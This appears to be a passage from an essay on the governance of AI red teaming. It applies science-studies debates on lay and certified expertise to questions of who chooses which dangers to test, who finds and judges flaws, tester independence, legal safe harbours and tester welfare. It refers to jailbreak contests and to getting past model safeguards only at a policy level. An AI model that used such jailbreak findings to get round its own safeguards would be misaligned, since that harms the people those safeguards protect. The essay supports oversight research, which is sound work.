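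The scientists also tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would help. They spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep in on each one. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

The farmers knew enough about sheep and hills to show that the experiment would fail, though Wynne doesn't claim that they could have corrected the soil chemistry. Collins and Evans therefore read the case as a meeting of two groups of specialists, only one of them certified. They use a thought experiment to separate the farmers' knowledge from their rights as owners. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have gained the owners' right to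 a say, but all the expertise would have stayed with the farmers.

Epstein (1995), in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, reports that some AIDS activists in the United States went further than the farmers and became full voting members of the National Institutes of Health committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. He identifies four tactics behind this. The activists learned the language of biomedicine, presented themselves as the voice of patients, joined moral arguments to scientific ones, and took sides in researchers' existing disputes over how to run trials. They argued, for example, that trials enrolled mostly middle-class white men and should instead represent everyone with the disease.

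Few groups could easily copy the AIDS activists Epstein studied. Epstein notes that the movement could draw on gay communities with money, political influence, and many doctors, scientists and other professionals. Protests outside government agencies also helped. Joubert's encyclopedia entry, also titled *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, summarises a drawback Epstein describes, which is that activists who became credible experts grew apart from colleagues who had not. Red teaming could have the same effect, since an outsider whom a developer invites back repeatedly may learn to see risks as the developer does.

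### Objections to sorting people by expertise

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, replied that citizens not only supply knowledge that experts lack but should also be able to challenge how officials have framed a question before experts try to answer it. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised Collins and Evans for starting from *core-sets*, the small groups of scientists who settle disputes in remote fields such as gravitational waves. Outsiders have little at stake in those disputes but a great deal at stake in whether a chatbot can help someone make a weapon.

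Collins and Evans admitted that it may become clear who the real experts were only after a dispute is over, though governments have to act earlier. They also admitted having little to say about why astronomers count as relevant experts and astrologers don't, beyond appealing to the kind of society they prefer. The review *Woolly thinking in the field*, in Times Higher Education, questioned Wynne's explanation that the farmers and scientists were defending their social identities.

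For red teaming, the most important objection is Jasanoff's, that a fully qualified panel can still give a good answer to the wrong question. Recognising experts in advance is less of a problem for finding jailbreaks, because a contest shows who can find them, but no contest can show who is best at deciding which dangers matter.

### Four roles in red teaming

Red teaming involves at least four jobs, which need different abilities and are already done by different people, but arguments about who should take part often treat it as one.

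| Role | What it requires | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the dangers to test | Knowledge of how harm happens, and some claim to speak for the people at risk | Mostly the developer's staff; invited experts can add to the list |
| Finding flaws | Skill at getting past safeguards, or deep knowledge of the subject when there are no set questions | Contest and bounty entrants, panels, government institutes, automated attackers |
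| Judging the flaws | Contributory expertise, or a good rubric that someone with that expertise wrote | Specialists and automated graders, usually working for the developer |
| Deciding what follows | Authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf | The developer, with occasional intervention by a government |

Internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, as Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI acknowledge. Their sample list of questions for testers includes a note that red teamers "should help shape these", so outsiders have some influence, but they still start from a list somebody else wrote. Majumdar and colleagues would bring red teams in much earlier, while a company could still ask whether a product should use AI at all.

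An organiser could also look for experience-based experts to help choose which dangers to test. A technician who has taught dozens of beginners may know better than a professor which steps beginners fail at. Experts who predicted the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices greatly overestimated how many would finish, so people with teaching experience like this might well improve a panel. But an organiser would probably miss them by asking for publications on the application form.

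Judging a flaw involves a technical question and a political one. Specialists should judge whether advice on growing a pathogen would work. But virologists have no special authority on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because that depends on what people are prepared to risk. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable. When they do, the company decides whether to write a new policy or change the model.

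Companies rarely say in advance how they will make such decisions. In the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, phrases such as "may consider" often qualify major steps like pausing development. It is also unclear from the policies who has the final say or a veto. All 12 companies scored 10% or less on committing to use red-team findings in their models of how harm could occur. The government can intervene, as it did when its restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but no outside tester had a formal role in that decision.

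The thought experiment about the financiers suggests how the public could have a say. Collins and Evans point out that people can express their interests through a survey or vote, or appoint somebody to represent them, but nobody can exercise a skill on another person's behalf. Citizens can therefore have a view on how much risk a company may impose on them without attacking a model themselves, but they need a legislature, regulator or other body that can set limits. Ahmad and colleagues similarly write that red teaming should go with thresholds set by someone outside the company.

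### When participation is cosmetic

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and three colleagues called the problem "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Participation as work includes labeling data for a company, often without recognition or good pay. In consultation, a designer interviews people but makes the decisions alone. Participation as justice requires a lasting relationship in which the people affected share power.

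Most contests are work by this classification and most panels are consultation. The 2023 DEF CON exercise is harder to classify. Its organisers made a serious effort to bring in people who rarely attend such events, but participants couldn't choose the challenges or decide what companies did about the results. Majumdar and colleagues make a related criticism of red teaming in general. They think it becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems, ranks them, fixes them and checks that the fixes cause no new ones.

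Some red-teaming tasks need only skill. A locksmith who tests a bank's doors doesn't expect a say in its lending, and a jailbreaker who attacks five set questions for a prize is in much the same position. An organiser who calls this arrangement a bounty isn't misleading anyone.

Inviting the public to judge can make a decision worse. In 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman said on television that anyone this didn't convince would not "be convinced by anything". Collins and Evans relate that other experts weren't convinced, because the organisers had removed the wheels of the wagon carrying the flask and there were no rails beyond the point of impact. Viewers couldn't know that wheels or rails might have made the collision worse.

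That December, American agencies deliberately crashed an airliner to test a fuel that they hoped would burn less readily. Viewers saw a huge fire and newspapers reported a failure. Specialists thought the test had been harsher than planned, and that some passengers could have escaped.

A contest can mislead people in much the same way. Anthropic would have misled the public if it had announced only that 183 people had failed to beat its 2024 filter, without adding that the filter was probably too strict to deploy.

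The charge that participation is cosmetic is therefore strongest when an organiser cites a large number of entrants to suggest that the public has approved a model. It is much weaker against a programme that claims only to look for flaws and then repairs them. But even a developer that does this well has to explain who, if anyone, represents the public when it chooses which dangers to test for and accepts the risk.

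### Testers whom developers choose, pay and silence

A developer normally picks its outside testers, pays many of them, and controls what they may publish. Each of these can bias what the public hears, even if every tester is honest.

Suppose evaluators examine 100 models and find a serious problem in 40. If developers block half of the unfavourable reports, the public sees 80 reports, 20 of them unfavourable. Readers would conclude that a quarter of the models have serious problems, rather than 40%. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies can say how often developers block or soften a report. A company can get the same effect less visibly by not rehiring the testers who find the most problems.

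Companies also pay their own auditors, but the law requires the audit and limits what else an auditor may sell to the same client. AI developers mostly operate without such rules, internal or external. In Stelling and colleagues' study, seven of the 12 safety policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Even the companies' critics find it hard to be independent. SaferAI, which carried out the study, had helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. It disclosed this in a footnote and published the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism.

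A company can give up one of these powers, as Microsoft did by making its gifts to university laboratories unconditional. But Microsoft still chose the laboratories, and a researcher who hopes for a second gift might hesitate to embarrass the company.

The European Union asks for more in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that pose the greatest risks, the code generally calls for evaluations by qualified independent outsiders, with exceptions, such as when a developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. It also requires developers to give outside evaluators access after release. Developers still choose the evaluators, but they must publish their selection criteria. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business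 days.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any. Stelling and colleagues note that breaking the framework can cost up to $1 million per violation, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Because the law holds companies to their own promises, it may encourage them to promise less.

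In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went beyond these requirements in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. Evaluators inside a company should be able to see problems that a short test of a finished model would miss. But both promises are voluntary, and neither company has publicly given evaluators the power to stop a release. The four organisations OpenAI named in November also depend on it for access, which could make them reluctant to disagree with it.

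### Testers whom nobody invited

Anyone with an account can test a released model without asking permission. But developers' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round safeguards, so an honest tester may lose her account or worry about a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour, in which companies promise not to sue people doing research in good faith, and a technical safe harbour, which protects those people's accounts from suspension. They argued that companies' own programmes for researchers are no substitute, since the company decides who gets in.

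Longpre and another group of colleagues extended the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They called for standard reports of AI flaws with agreed rules for researchers, and for developers to accept reports on a wide range of problems and protect the people who send them. They also wanted a shared system for passing each report to every company it might affect. Gray Swan's contest supports this last proposal, because attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on other companies' models too.

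Safe harbours are harder to justify in frontier risk domains than for problems such as biased answers. A developer can't tell a biologist who gets past a filter in good faith from an attacker who does the same, and suspending suspicious accounts is one of its safeguards. If a company promised never to suspend anyone who claimed to be doing research, attackers would claim to be doing research too.

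A narrower rule could avoid most of this. The developer could promise not to sue anyone who promptly reported a jailbreak and stopped once the safeguard had clearly failed, while keeping the right to suspend the account during an investigation. Universities or other independent bodies could register testers beforehand, an approach that Longpre and colleagues also considered for protecting accounts. This would still be screening, but the developer wouldn't control it. It would also allow for people who want to publish, like the researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and received a public reply from Anthropic.

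### What testers risk and what they gain

Red-teamers spend hours thinking like attackers and reading harmful material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can make them less productive or harm them psychologically, and that those from marginalised groups are at particular risk. Majumdar and colleagues repeat the warning in almost the same words, so the two papers are probably not separate evidence. Neither estimates how often this harm occurs. The danger seems greatest in tests for abuse or hatred aimed at the testers themselves. For a virologist checking laboratory advice, the strain may come more from knowing something alarming that she can't discuss.

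Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Contests that pay only winners do poorly on fair pay. Organisers can get informed consent even when the questions are secret by describing the kind of material beforehand and letting people leave without penalty. A confidentiality agreement should also allow testers to talk to a doctor or therapist about how the work has affected them, without revealing the hazardous details.

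Testers also gain from the work. Contests bring prizes and sometimes job offers, and panels bring contacts inside a leading company. People who see a model before release get the head start that Ahmad and colleagues regard as unfair. A developer could limit that head start by asking testers to hold back their own projects on a model until the public can use it. This would be a small burden for most testers, and the developer wouldn't need to delay or approve what they say about the model's safety.
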